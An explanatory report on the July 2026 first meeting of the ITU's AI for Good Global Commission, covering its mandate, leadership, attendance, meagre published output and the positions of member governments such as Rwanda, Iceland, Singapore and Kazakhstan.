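# The first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, Geneva, 8 July 2026

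## The commission and the week in which it met

The AI for Good Global Commission is an advisory body on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, convened it in the summer of 2026 with 44 founding members, most of them presidents, ministers, company heads and leaders of UN agencies. The commissioners, as the ITU calls them, first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026, during the AI for Good Global Summit, the ITU's yearly conference on uses of AI. The commission can bring its members together, study questions and publish appeals in the hope that the leaders of governments and AI companies will act on them, but it cannot make rules for anyone.

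### The ITU and its summit

The ITU was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN. It coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets international technical standards and works to extend internet access, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). It has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong. Companies thus had a formal place in the agency before the commission gave some of their chief executives a seat. The ITU describes its 48-state Council as its governing body between plenipotentiary conferences, the full meetings of its members held every four years. At the latest conference, in November 2026, member states elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin to a second term as Secretary-General, the ITU announced.

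AI is a fairly recent but now large part of this work. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), submitted to the Council in March 2026, Bogdan-Martin counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications in print or in preparation.

The summit began in Geneva in 2017. In *Together for AI for Good*, her keynote at the latest summit, Bogdan-Martin (2026) traced it to a conviction that AI, used responsibly, could help against hunger, disease and a warming planet. About 500 people attended at first, according to the attendance chart in ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), a set of slides for the Council. The summit went online during the pandemic, and by 2025 it had moved into Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. ITU (2025) counted more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries that year, and ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global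 push* (2026) reports more than 12,000 from 177 countries for 2026. Both totals include a second event that ITU runs alongside the summit, so they overstate the summit's own attendance.

The summit is something between a UN conference and a trade fair. The 2026 programme had 14 themes, from food and agriculture to quantum computing, and the ITU promised more than 100 demonstrations, including a robot cellist, a hand exoskeleton and a robot that makes raclette. Sponsors buy diamond, gold or silver packages. The ITU also sells passes, but state delegations, UN agencies and civil society delegations get in free. More than 50 UN bodies are partners, and the Swiss government is co-convener. The ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes the summit as a place for finding, showing and spreading AI solutions that work. The commission grew out of this summit, which has never been mainly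 about negotiating limits on AI.

### Launch and leadership

Axios first reported the commission on 1 July 2026 in an exclusive, *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*. The formal announcement, Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), is dated 2 July, which is why some later accounts give that day as the launch. Axios listed a policymaker from Saudi Arabia among the members, but the official list of 44 includes no Saudi official.

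The commission's co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the President of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, chair and chief executive of the American business software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. The commission's founding text makes her post permanent, while the co-chairs will serve "an initial term", as the trade news service Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* reported. The ITU will therefore keep its place in the leadership even if the co-chairs change.

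Pairing heads of state with chief executives was common that summer. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had invited AI executives to a working lunch at their summit in Évian, France. In the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) see the commission as a formal version of the same development, one that gives company leaders, who had previously attended by invitation, a standing seat beside heads of government.

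### The mandate

The AI for Good Global Commission sets out its purpose in two short texts, the founding statement *Strategic Overview* and the web page *About the Commission*. Both start from the observation that AI used to produce information and now also reasons, decides and acts, often through AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The commission says it aims to go beyond dialogue and help find "practical pathways" to stronger trust in AI, responsible innovation and greater human capability. Neither text gives a budget, a deadline or a measure of success for these pathways.

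The commission's work has three focus areas. The first, AI Trust, covers how much intervention responsible AI development needs and where it should come from, while protecting innovation and economic resilience. The wording does not specify whether governments, standards bodies or AI companies should intervene. This is understandable because the commission's members would answer differently, as governments are "miles apart" on how to regulate AI, according to Axios.

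AI Access concerns infrastructure and skills. The commission wants to close the gaps that keep countries, especially developing ones, from adopting AI quickly and responsibly. According to the launch announcement, 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, are still offline and so have no access to AI's advances. Under AI Impact, commissioners will look for the global challenges that AI is best suited to address, then seek joint commitments from governments and companies to speed up solutions.

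The commission is more ambitious on access and impact, where it proposes to close gaps and forge commitments, than on trust, where it proposes to examine a question. Before the first meeting, Benioff told Axios that members would concentrate on AI infrastructure, on AI's effect on health, education, food security and disaster response, and on trust and safety, in that order. The order in a press quote may mean little, but it is consistent with the written mandate, under which the commission is to help spread AI and to study restraint. The commission does say it will revisit its priorities as new capabilities emerge.

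The *Strategic Overview* covers more uncomfortable subjects than the three headings suggest. Its familiar topics are the potential and limits of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), the shortage of reliable data in many languages, the readiness of workers, and how to balance fast innovation with transparency and accountability. It also raises three harder questions.

- How should societies respond when AI has unintended or harmful consequences?
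- How does the concentration of computing power and data affect the way AI develops?
- What will growing reliance on generative AI do to people's judgment, learning and resilience, especially among the young?

The second of these directly concerns the commissioners, who include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon and senior executives of Microsoft and Google. These companies make or own much of the computing power in question. The commission could learn a great deal about concentration from these members, but it might not publish findings that go against their interests. None of the three focus areas mentions concentration or young people by name, so it is unclear where in the programme the commission will address either question. The *Strategic Overview* also proposes to draw lessons from governments' attempts to manage social media platforms, while the website refers only to lessons from "earlier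 technology waves".

### How it works, and what it cannot do

The commission describes its method as convening, examining and advocating. Convening means bringing leaders together, which commissioners will do once a year at the summit. The website's description of these leaders changed over the summer of 2026. At the end of June, it listed government, business, civil society (organisations independent of government and business, such as charities and rights groups) and international institutions. The August version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* dropped civil society from the list and added a promise that more commissioners would join and widen the range of views.

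The commission is meant to examine how people, data, applications and AI agents work together at every stage from building AI to using it. It says it will rely on international data, scientific research and experience with earlier technologies. Its output should come from its advocacy, through planned calls to action that each combine a brief statement of shared priorities with concrete initiatives. The initiatives matter more than the statements, because UN meetings routinely produce such statements.

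The ITU supplies the secretariat. Commissioners run countries and very large companies and have one fixed meeting a year, so ITU staff will probably do much of the preparation and drafting, as well as any follow-up between summits. The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, set up in 2010 to promote internet access.

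This arrangement gives the commission no authority over governments or companies, and a call to action from it binds no one, including the commissioners. Carey (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission*, a report for the trade publication UC Today, found that the commission has no regulatory authority, enforcement mechanism or binding mandate. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, came to the same conclusion after the summit, writing that the commission "can't make rules" and that its mandate is practical by design. He suggested that it might still make things harder for states and companies that want to act alone.

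### The rest of the week

The commission first met on Wednesday, 8 July 2026, during what the ITU called Geneva Digital Week (6 to 10 July). The summit ran from 7 to 10 July. Three other UN undertakings accompanied it, each more firmly based on member states' decisions than the commission is.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened the week, on 6 and 7 July. It is a yearly forum in which every UN member state can discuss the governance of AI with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 by adopting a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The resolution carried out a promise that states had made a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital cooperation. The Dialogue does not cover military AI or make binding rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed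 and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. More than 4,200 people from over 170 countries took part in the first session, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an account from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Tanner and colleagues point out that the present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and that the General Assembly will then have to consider whether the Dialogue continues.

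Over 1,500 written submissions came in before the Dialogue. The ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. The commission's programme includes capacity-building under access and safety under trust, but it uses more active language about capacity-building.

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Once a year they summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without telling governments what policy to adopt. The UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, excluded UN staff, and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. The commission's *Strategic Overview*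 contains no comparable rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, of the Philippines, chair the panel. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July, the day the commission became public, and the chairs presented it at the Dialogue. The panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. UN (2026) put this problem at the centre of its announcement.

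The oldest of the three is the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that began in the early 2000s. The ITU set up the yearly WSIS Forum with UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the UN's trade and development body (eTrade for all, *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum 2026*). In December 2025 the General Assembly extended its mandate to 2035. The forum met from 6 to 10 July and covers digital technology in general, including AI. It regularly asks outsiders what should be on the agenda, and for the 2026 edition the ITU received more than 700 contributions, 29 per cent from governments and 26 per cent from civil society (ITU, 2026).

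The commission says it will complement the Dialogue and the panel, but has not explained how. Munga (2026), a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the field "crowded" in the commentary *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* and asked what the commission could deliver that the others could not. Among other things, she suggested that it could work out practical responses to the risks and opportunities the panel lists each year, since the panel itself is not allowed to prescribe them. This would fit the 2025 resolution, which encourages UN agencies such as the ITU to use the panel's findings when they help countries build AI capacity. The ITU is well placed to arrange this because it belongs to the joint secretariat of both the Dialogue and the panel.

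## What happened on 8 July and what the meeting produced

On 8 July, the commission's first day, the two co-chairs and the vice-chair explained the commission to an audience at the summit. A good deal is on record about this public session, but very little about the meeting the commissioners held afterwards. The ITU reported the result of that meeting two days later, in a single sentence.

### The order of the day

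The summit held its formal opening ceremony on Wednesday, 8 July, its second day. The WSIS Forum held its own the same day, ITU announced. Halla Tómasdóttir, the President of Iceland and one of the commissioners, gave an opening address at the summit. Kagame also spoke there before turning to the commission, according to KT Press' *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*, a Rwandan news report with the fullest account of the launch.

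The launch was a fireside chat between Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin. Kagame then chaired the commission's first meeting, with the other two beside him, according to his website.

Rwandan news sites disagree about the day. KT Press reports that Kagame spoke at the launch on a Tuesday, while Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission* (2026) puts both the launch and the meeting on Wednesday. "Tuesday" is probably a mistake, because KT Press also mentions Kagame's earlier speech at the summit, which fits Wednesday, the day of the opening ceremony, better than the day before. It is just possible, though, that the conversation took place on Tuesday the 7th and the meeting a day later. Umunota wrongly places the meeting after the summit, which ran until 10 July. The ITU and the RCC, a regional body of communications authorities from post-Soviet countries, both place it during the summit.

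KT Press quotes all three speakers from the launch. From the meeting itself, these accounts quote only Kagame's opening remarks, in which he asked for practical results and warned against wider inequality. His website has him speaking of "the era of data-driven growth", while Umunota's report has "the age of data". The two passages make the same points in nearly the same order, so they are probably separate translations or paraphrases of one speech. Umunota reports that he made the remarks at the opening of the commission's first session, but the website does not say where he made them.

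Kagame's office and the two news sites do not say when the meeting began, how long it lasted or whether reporters could attend. They do not mention a written agenda, minutes or a recording, and neither does the ITU in its press releases of 8 and 10 July. Outsiders therefore know about the discussion only from short summaries by the ITU, which convened the meeting, and by governments with a member on the commission, all of which have reason to present the meeting as a success.

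### Who was there

The official list names the commission's 44 members but does not show who attended on 8 July, and the ITU's closing release gives no attendance figure. The ITU attributes the call for action only to "Commissioners", which leaves unclear how many of them backed it. A call from all 44, including the heads of the largest chip and cloud companies, would carry more weight than one from only some of them.

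Kagame's office confirms that the three leaders attended. Tómasdóttir's attendance is equally well established. The President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she attended the first meeting as a founding member. The page is dated 9 July but describes her summit address as "today" and her speech to the closing session of the Global Dialogue as "yesterday". The Dialogue closed on 7 July, so her staff must have written the text on the 8th.

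For other members the evidence is weaker, though some of it is still good.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, planned to attend both the launch and the meeting, according to her ministry's notice *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), issued on 7 July, the day her trip began. She very probably went, since ministers rarely drop out of a meeting abroad the day before, but the notice records only her plan.

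Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, probably attended the meeting too. He was in Geneva for the summit, and his government published an account of what the commission discussed. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan's National Pavilion* (2026) reports that he was at the opening of his country's pavilion at the summit.

It is less clear whether Alar Karis, then President of Estonia, attended the meeting. Logos Press' *Geneva Hosts Debate on Europe’s Sovereign AI at AI for Good Summit*, a Moldovan preview of the summit, listed him among the participants. UN Photo's *Secretary-General Meets with President of Estonia in Geneva* shows him with António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, during the Global Dialogue. This places Karis in Geneva on 6 or 7 July but does not confirm that he was at the Commission's meeting on 8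 July.

The musician will.i.am (William Adams) is a commissioner and an ITU goodwill ambassador for digital skills. ITU reported that he spoke at summit events throughout the week. That makes it plausible that he attended the commission's meeting, but does not establish that he did.

Benioff is the only company head whom Kagame's office names as attending the meeting. A week earlier, Axios listed others as commission members, among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft, as well as a Nigerian policymaker. The office of Iceland's president lists Emma Theofelus, Namibia's information and technology minister, as a fellow commissioner. These membership lists don't show whether any of them attended.

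Microsoft and Amazon may have planned to send people other than their commissioners, Smith and Jassy, to Geneva. ITU's May list of planned summit speakers included Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs, and Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. The list covered the summit's public stages, so it does not show who, if anyone, represented the two companies in the commission's own meeting. The commission's public description of how it works includes no rule on whether commissioners may send deputies.

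### What they discussed

The table compares what Benioff told Axios the first meeting would cover with the descriptions that circulated just before it, the ITU's summary afterwards, and a sentence in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Zhaslan Madiyev Joins the AI for Good Global Commission*. That sentence is the longest account of what the meeting covered.

| When | Source | Topics, in the order given |
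|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Benioff, to Axios | AI infrastructure; health, education, food security and disaster response; trust and safety |
| 7 July | Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Trust; access; real-world challenges |
| 8 July, ahead of the meeting | ITU | Trust; access; real-world challenges |
| After the meeting | Government of Kazakhstan | Areas of international cooperation; trustworthy AI; the digital divide; access to modern technologies |
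| 10 July | ITU | Trust; equitable access; real-world AI solutions |

Benioff's broad subjects appear in the later accounts. Trust is in every row, and his infrastructure corresponds roughly to what those accounts call access or the digital divide. His specific applications match less well. Kagame mentioned health care and education in his opening remarks, along with energy, which Benioff had not listed, but neither the ITU nor Kazakhstan's government mentions food security or disaster response in describing the discussion. Benioff's four fields were the summit's usual ones. The ITU gave the same four, in the same order, when it described on 8 July what AI was already improving. He may have been describing the summit's general programme more than a worked-out agenda for the meeting.

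Benioff had also promised "trust and safety", but both later accounts mention only trust. The omission may mean little in a one-sentence summary, though safety had been prominent in Geneva that week. Guterres put it first among the four priorities he gave the Global Dialogue, ahead of red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute that reports on UN meetings. Trust and safety are separate questions, since people can trust an unsafe system, and a body that wants AI to spread quickly has an obvious interest in trust. The material published by the ITU and the Kazakh government doesn't show whether the commissioners discussed the dangers of the technology itself or mainly the public's confidence in it.

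The discussion was probably not very detailed. If all 44 members had come to a two-hour meeting, each could have spoken for less than three minutes.

### What came out of it

The ITU reported the meeting's output in one sentence of its closing release of 10 July: "Commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions". The rest of the sentence praises AI's potential to address global challenges. IISD repeated this account in its summary of the week and reported no other results.

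Almost all of this had been published before the commissioners met. On 7 July Singapore's ministry wrote that the commission would look for ways to strengthen trust, expand access and use AI on real-world problems, and the ITU used nearly the same words on the morning of the meeting. These are also the commission's three focus areas, in the same order. The closing release adds only that action should be urgent and access equitable. The commissioners may well have agreed on more than that, but if so, the ITU did not report it.

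By the commission's own standard, its calls to action should come with concrete initiatives. The sentence of 10 July contains none, and the ITU did not say which governments or companies the commissioners were calling on. The release also did not mention a communiqué, a working group, a pledge, a budget or a deadline.

It is unclear whether this was a call to action as the commission uses the term. The ITU published no wording that the commissioners had agreed on, and press offices often write "called for urgent action" to sum up a discussion in which several people said that something was urgent. The commission may therefore not have issued its first call yet, and if it did, the call was incomplete.

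The office of Iceland's president, a founding member, describes the commission's task as including policy recommendations, and Umunota also writes of practical recommendations. Advising governments on what laws or policies to adopt would go further than the call to action described by the commission itself.

The ITU announced no work plan, division into groups or date for the secretariat to report back, though even an introductory meeting normally produces something of this sort. The commission had been public for only a week, and new bodies usually spend their first meeting on introductions and on how they will work. Few would expect 44 presidents, ministers and executives to settle joint projects in one sitting. Kagame had told members that the point was to turn whatever they agreed into practical outcomes, but outsiders cannot check whether that happens without knowing what the members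 agreed.

Another advisory body, the International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience, held its final meeting in Geneva that week, at the WSIS Forum. It deals with the undersea cables that carry over 99 per cent of the world's data traffic. ITU reported that it adopted a report with recommendations, which shows that a high-level body without powers can produce a document that others can read and criticise. The commission was only holding its first meeting, so it would be fairer to compare the two after the commission has had a few years to produce something similar.

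Several other announcements of the week are easy to credit to the commission by mistake, partly because the summit and the commission share the AI for Good name. The ITU attributes none of them to the commissioners:

- AI for Good, the ITU's wider programme, announced a focus group on AI agents.
- The AI Skills Coalition, a training initiative under the same programme, gained three new partners.
- Partner2Connect, an ITU coalition that collects pledges for internet access, passed its target of 100 billion dollars.

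The dates of the next world AI summit also became public on 6 July. The summit, which is separate from the ITU's yearly event, will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

### From July to December 2026

There is little public record of the commission's activity since July. Its clearest promise for the months after the meeting was to add commissioners. This promise was not on its website at the end of June, but the Icelandic presidency's page repeated it on 9 July, so the commission decided to expand, or at least to advertise that it would, around the time of the first meeting. In August the promise still included no names, number or date.

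Alar Karis, a founding member of the commission, has since reached the end of his time in office as president of Estonia. On 2 September, Estonia's parliament elected Ülle Madise, a constitutional lawyer, as president with 71 votes; she needed 68, according to Valimised.ee, the country's elections website. *Estonia elects constitutional lawyer Ulle Madise as new president* (Jegelevicius, 2026) reported that she was due to succeed Karis on 12 October. In August, his profile on the AI for Good Global Commission's website, *H.E. President Alar Karis*, correctly gave his title as President of the Republic.

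His departure leaves his seat in doubt, because the commission's page does not specify whether a seat belongs to a person or to an office. If it belongs to the person, the commission keeps an experienced scientist and former university rector who can no longer commit his government to anything. If it belongs to the office, Madise would take over a project she had no part in founding. Either could work, but the commission relies on serving presidents and ministers, so this will come up repeatedly, and any initiative it launches will need to continue after the people who agreed to it leave office.

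ITU announced that its member states had re-elected Bogdan-Martin in November and elected Adel Darwish as Deputy Secretary-General. Bogdan-Martin, who launched the commission, therefore still runs the commission's secretariat. The date of the vote had been in doubt. The conference was due to open in Doha on 9 November, but on 25 August the ITU Council held an extraordinary session on whether the security situation in the region allowed this, according to RCC (2026). The alternative was to hold it in Geneva in January 2027.

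The ITU had other public occasions that autumn relevant to the commission's themes. One was Digital@UNGA on 21 September, a set of sessions on digital transformation that the ITU lists among Bogdan-Martin's activities. Another was COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, where the ITU scheduled its own programme for 16 and 17 November and invited organisations to sign an AI pledge committing them to "advancing climate-conscious AI". The pledge resembles the joint commitments that the commission wants to arrange under AI Impact, but the ITU presents it as part of its Green Digital Action programme.

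The commissioners are next due to meet at the 2027 AI for Good summit, but their page gives no date for it. The Global Dialogue's second session in May and the world AI summit in June will also compete for leaders' time.

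## What the presidents and ministers argued

The governments on the commission all argue that AI will benefit countries that have electricity, computing power, skilled people and rules that the public trusts. They say most countries lack at least one of these and can seldom get it without the companies that own the technology. They therefore think it is worth joining a body that brings presidents and ministers together with the heads of those companies. Although the commission cannot give anyone orders, companies can provide investment, training and cheaper computing power without a treaty.

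Very little of this argument comes from the commission's own meeting. Kagame probably made some remarks there, but the other leaders made their case at the summit, at the Global Dialogue or through their ministries. Their speeches show what positions they brought to the meeting, but not what they told the executives there.

### Kagame on connectivity, rivalry and African AI

Paul Kagame said that connectivity "is no longer the end goal", in remarks his website published beside its account of the launch and the first meeting. His 15 years working on connectivity as co-chair of the Broadband Commission give the claim some weight. He argued that economies are moving on to growth driven by data, and that the commission must keep this change from widening existing divisions. He did not explain how AI might widen them, but his summit speech the same day suggests that a country can bring its whole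 population online and still fall behind if it lacks computing power, reliable electricity and people with the right training. He added that conversation was not the objective, and that whatever the members agreed had to lead to practical outcomes.

At the public launch, Kagame urged governments not to treat AI as another arena for rivalry between states. KT Press reported him as saying that success would depend less on technical breakthroughs than on whether governments and businesses were willing to work together. In his summit speech, he argued that competition between powers shifts attention away from development, according to *Kagame Sets Out Three Priorities to Make AI Work for Everyone* (Mwasa, 2026). He cited the Broadband Commission as proof that cooperation works, saying it "actually delivered results", including better internet access across Africa. Access did grow over those years,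 but mobile operators had their own commercial reasons to build networks, so the growth alone does not show how much the Broadband Commission contributed.

A country that has to take sides loses some of its possible suppliers, so Kagame's wish is easy to understand. But rivalry can also benefit a smaller state, as Kazakhstan's example shows. In Washington on 25 June, thirteen days before the commission met, Madiyev signed his country's accession to Pax Silica, a US initiative on supply chains for AI and chips, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). He told a government session that he expects membership to help Kazakhstan move from exporting raw materials to making more valuable products, as reported in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital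 Economy*.

In Shanghai nine days after the commission's meeting, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host the first meeting of a new global AI organisation in Astana and proposed Kazakhstan as the site of its Central Asian office, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body’s First Meeting* (2026). In the same speech he praised China's "remarkable achievements" in AI, his office, Akorda, reported in *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Kazakhstan had courted Washington, the ITU and Beijing in little more than three weeks. Its government seems to expect competition between powers to bring it offers.

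Kagame also made his most ambitious claim in the summit speech, saying that Africans are "no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology" and want to build it and deploy it at scale. He based this on the continent's people, who will make up the world's largest workforce by 2050. Mwasa lists Kagame's three priorities as digital infrastructure, education and skills, and governance that makes AI accountable and earns public trust. Umunota's *Kagame calls for Africa to become an AI creator* (2026) instead lists computing capacity, internet connections and affordable electricity. These are all parts of digital infrastructure, so a reader of Umunota alone would miss Kagame's call for governance. But Kagame did not want doubts about AI to hold countries back.

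Kagame gave the example of Rwanda's Health Intelligence Center, which uses AI to analyse live data and predict disease outbreaks. The center puts AI to good use, but Kagame said that using AI was no longer enough. For most African countries, building AI will probably mean, for some years, creating applications and local-language data on top of foreign models. That would be progress, but it would leave them reliant on a few foreign companies.

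### Who should share in the rules

Halla Tómasdóttir, the President of Iceland, made the broadest case for cooperation. In her opening address to the summit, quoted on the presidential website, she argued that no country can govern AI alone, that "no company can earn trust alone", and that no generation should have to live with decisions it had no part in shaping.

Tómasdóttir's first claim is plainly true of Iceland, which has about 400,000 people and gets most of its AI from abroad. It is less true of the United States and China, which can regulate the largest developers on their own soil and whose governments have no seat on the commission. Her second claim, that a company cannot earn trust alone, implies that someone outside the company must be able to check its assurances about its products. She did not say who that should be.

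Tómasdóttir asked for young people to take part in making policy, and at least one commissioner is young. Emma Theofelus of Namibia is 30 and was a youth activist and junior mayor of Windhoek before she entered government, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — H.E. Emma Theofelus*. But Theofelus sits on the commission as a minister, and one young minister cannot make policy on behalf of a generation.

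Other European governments made similar arguments at the Global Dialogue. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, wanted AI governance to put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, Swissinfo reported. The EU, speaking for Estonia and its other member states, treated involving non-governmental groups as being as important as having all UN members present, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

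Alar Karis of Estonia was also in Geneva that week, but the best evidence of his views in 2026 comes from two earlier speeches. Arab News' *‘No country and no community’ should be left behind in digital transformation* (2026) reports that he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February that digital change should leave "no country and no community" behind, and that Estonia wanted to help others build secure and inclusive digital systems. He also wanted AI to interpret the principles of the UN Charter, including self-defence and human rights, as the UN's founders and members understand them. He feared that otherwise many people could come to see malicious readings of the Charter as reasonable. According to Arab News, he praised the UN for setting up the Global Dialogue, which he called an inclusive platform.

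A month later, at a summit on teaching in Tallinn, he was more tentative. The Baltic Times' *Karis* (2026) reported him saying that nobody yet knows exactly how to "tame" AI so that it consistently creates value, in education or in other fields.

### Choosing whom to depend on

Small states will buy most of their AI from others, and both Karis and Josephine Teo of Singapore have thought about how to do so without losing control. In October 2025, Karis argued to ten other EU heads of state that no country or company can be fully sovereign in digital matters, so countries should aim for "conscious interdependence", which means knowing what they depend on and acting accordingly. He also objected to the idea that Europe should champion restrictions, according to The Baltic Times' *President Karis* (2025), and wanted governments to encourage the use of AI across the public and private sectors.

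Teo turned much the same concern into a request to the commission. On 8 July she took part in a public panel at the summit that introduced the new body, with Bogdan-Martin as moderator. Asked what she would like to see from it, she named three things, according to Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Response*:

- a way for countries to share experience of using AI well;
- guidance on keeping enough autonomy to choose "who we buy from, what we buy, and on what terms";
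- help in making AI use broad and resilient enough to last, which she said individual projects would not achieve.

The second request is the most pointed that any minister is on record as making of the commission. Buyers of AI services would benefit from knowing which contract terms make it hard to switch supplier, what a fair price is and which data they should keep at home. Some commission members know the answers because they run companies that sell these services, but they also benefit when customers find it hard to leave. Advice on this subject would therefore be a good early sign that governments can get something from the commission that the companies would not have volunteered.

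### What each country offers and seeks

The table lists the positions of eight governments and the source of each. Saudi Arabia has no commissioner on the official list, but its minister was active in Geneva that week.

| Country | Where it set out its position | What it offers | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (Kagame) | Public launch, summit speech and probably the commission's meeting, 8 July | Experience from the Broadband Commission | Computing power, electricity, skills |
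| Iceland (Tómasdóttir) | Summit opening, 8 July | Political support for shared governance | A role for young people in decisions |
| Estonia (Karis) | Speeches outside Geneva, October 2025 to March 2026 | Help with secure digital systems | Interdependence that countries understand |
| Singapore (Teo) | Global Dialogue, 7 July; summit panel, 8 July | Testing methods and standards | Partners, and guidance for buyers |
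| Saudi Arabia (Alswaha) | Ministry statement, 7 July | Energy, infrastructure, language models | A place as a link between regions |
| Kazakhstan (Madiyev) | Ministry statement after the meeting; summit pavilion | Energy and a site for data centres | Modern technology and a part in its supply chains |
| Namibia (Theofelus) | Global Dialogue, 6 and 7 July | A developing country's view of AI's harms | Investment, skills, equitable access |
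| Nigeria (Tijani) | Ministry statement before the meeting | Experience with AI policy and training | Opportunities for its young people |

Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, argued that the world should move from discussing internet access as a human right to recognising access to AI as one (Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps*, 2026). He reasoned that because a few countries hold most of the advanced models and data centres, they share a responsibility towards the rest. His ministry does not say on which stage he spoke.

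Saudi Arabia would also gain from such a right, because governments that accepted a duty to give their people access to AI would need computing power, and Saudi Arabia intends to offer some. Alswaha presented the kingdom as a supplier with energy, reliable digital infrastructure, a location between East and West, and language models that would serve people whom existing AI serves poorly. *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva* (2026), from Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, reports that he met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados during the Dialogue to discuss infrastructure and training.

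Kazakhstan has a similar plan with less money behind it. At its summit pavilion, it advertised a data centre of up to 1 gigawatt near one of the country's largest energy hubs, Kazakhstan Today reported. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It also presented a supercomputing cluster and a National AI Platform that runs more than 450 AI agents for public services. Madiyev's delegation had discussed data centres with the head of the Emirati AI company G42 in Dubai earlier in the year, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Bets on Energy-to-AI Pivot at World Government Summit 2026* (2026). Kazakhstan's government has published no quotation from Madiyev about the commission, but it said his seat recognises the country's contribution to cooperation on AI.

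Singapore lacks spare land and cheap energy, and instead offers methods for testing and governing AI. It wants AI governance to be "portable", so that a company that passes a test in one country does not have to start again in the next. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said Minister Josephine Teo would present AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, and a sandbox in which companies try out ways of checking them. At the Global Dialogue, she said that Singapore was working with the standards bodies ISO and IEC on a common way to test generative AI, and that 11 South-East Asian states had a framework agreement to develop common rules for data that crosses borders. She also argued that people will not use a technology they do not trust (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

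Teo also acknowledged that although individuals in Singapore use generative AI a great deal, the country finds it harder to get value from AI across companies and whole industries. It has therefore set up National AI Missions in manufacturing, health care, finance and connectivity, which together produce 40 per cent of its GDP. One aim is to double or triple the number of aircraft Singapore can handle. Singapore needs partners for this, and Teo hoped the commission would bring them together on a global scale.

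Namibia is starting from much further behind, and Theofelus asked the Global Dialogue for more investment in digital infrastructure, for skills and for equitable access to AI (Simeon, 2026, *Namibia calls for greater investment and global cooperation to bridge AI divide*). At the closing session she warned that biased AI could undo progress towards gender equality, particularly by adding to the violence that women suffer through technology (Simeon, 2026, *Theofelus warns that biased AI threatens gains in gender equality*).

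Bosun Tijani of Nigeria took a middle position. In a statement before the meeting, he said that AI's benefits must reach "all countries and all people" and create opportunities for young people. Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy promised in *Honourable Minister, Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Joins AI for Good Global Commission* that he would share the country's experience with AI policy and developing talent. Nigeria has also been looking for partners abroad. Tijani took one of three planning meetings for a National AI Trust to London, according to Warwick Business School, which hosted it.

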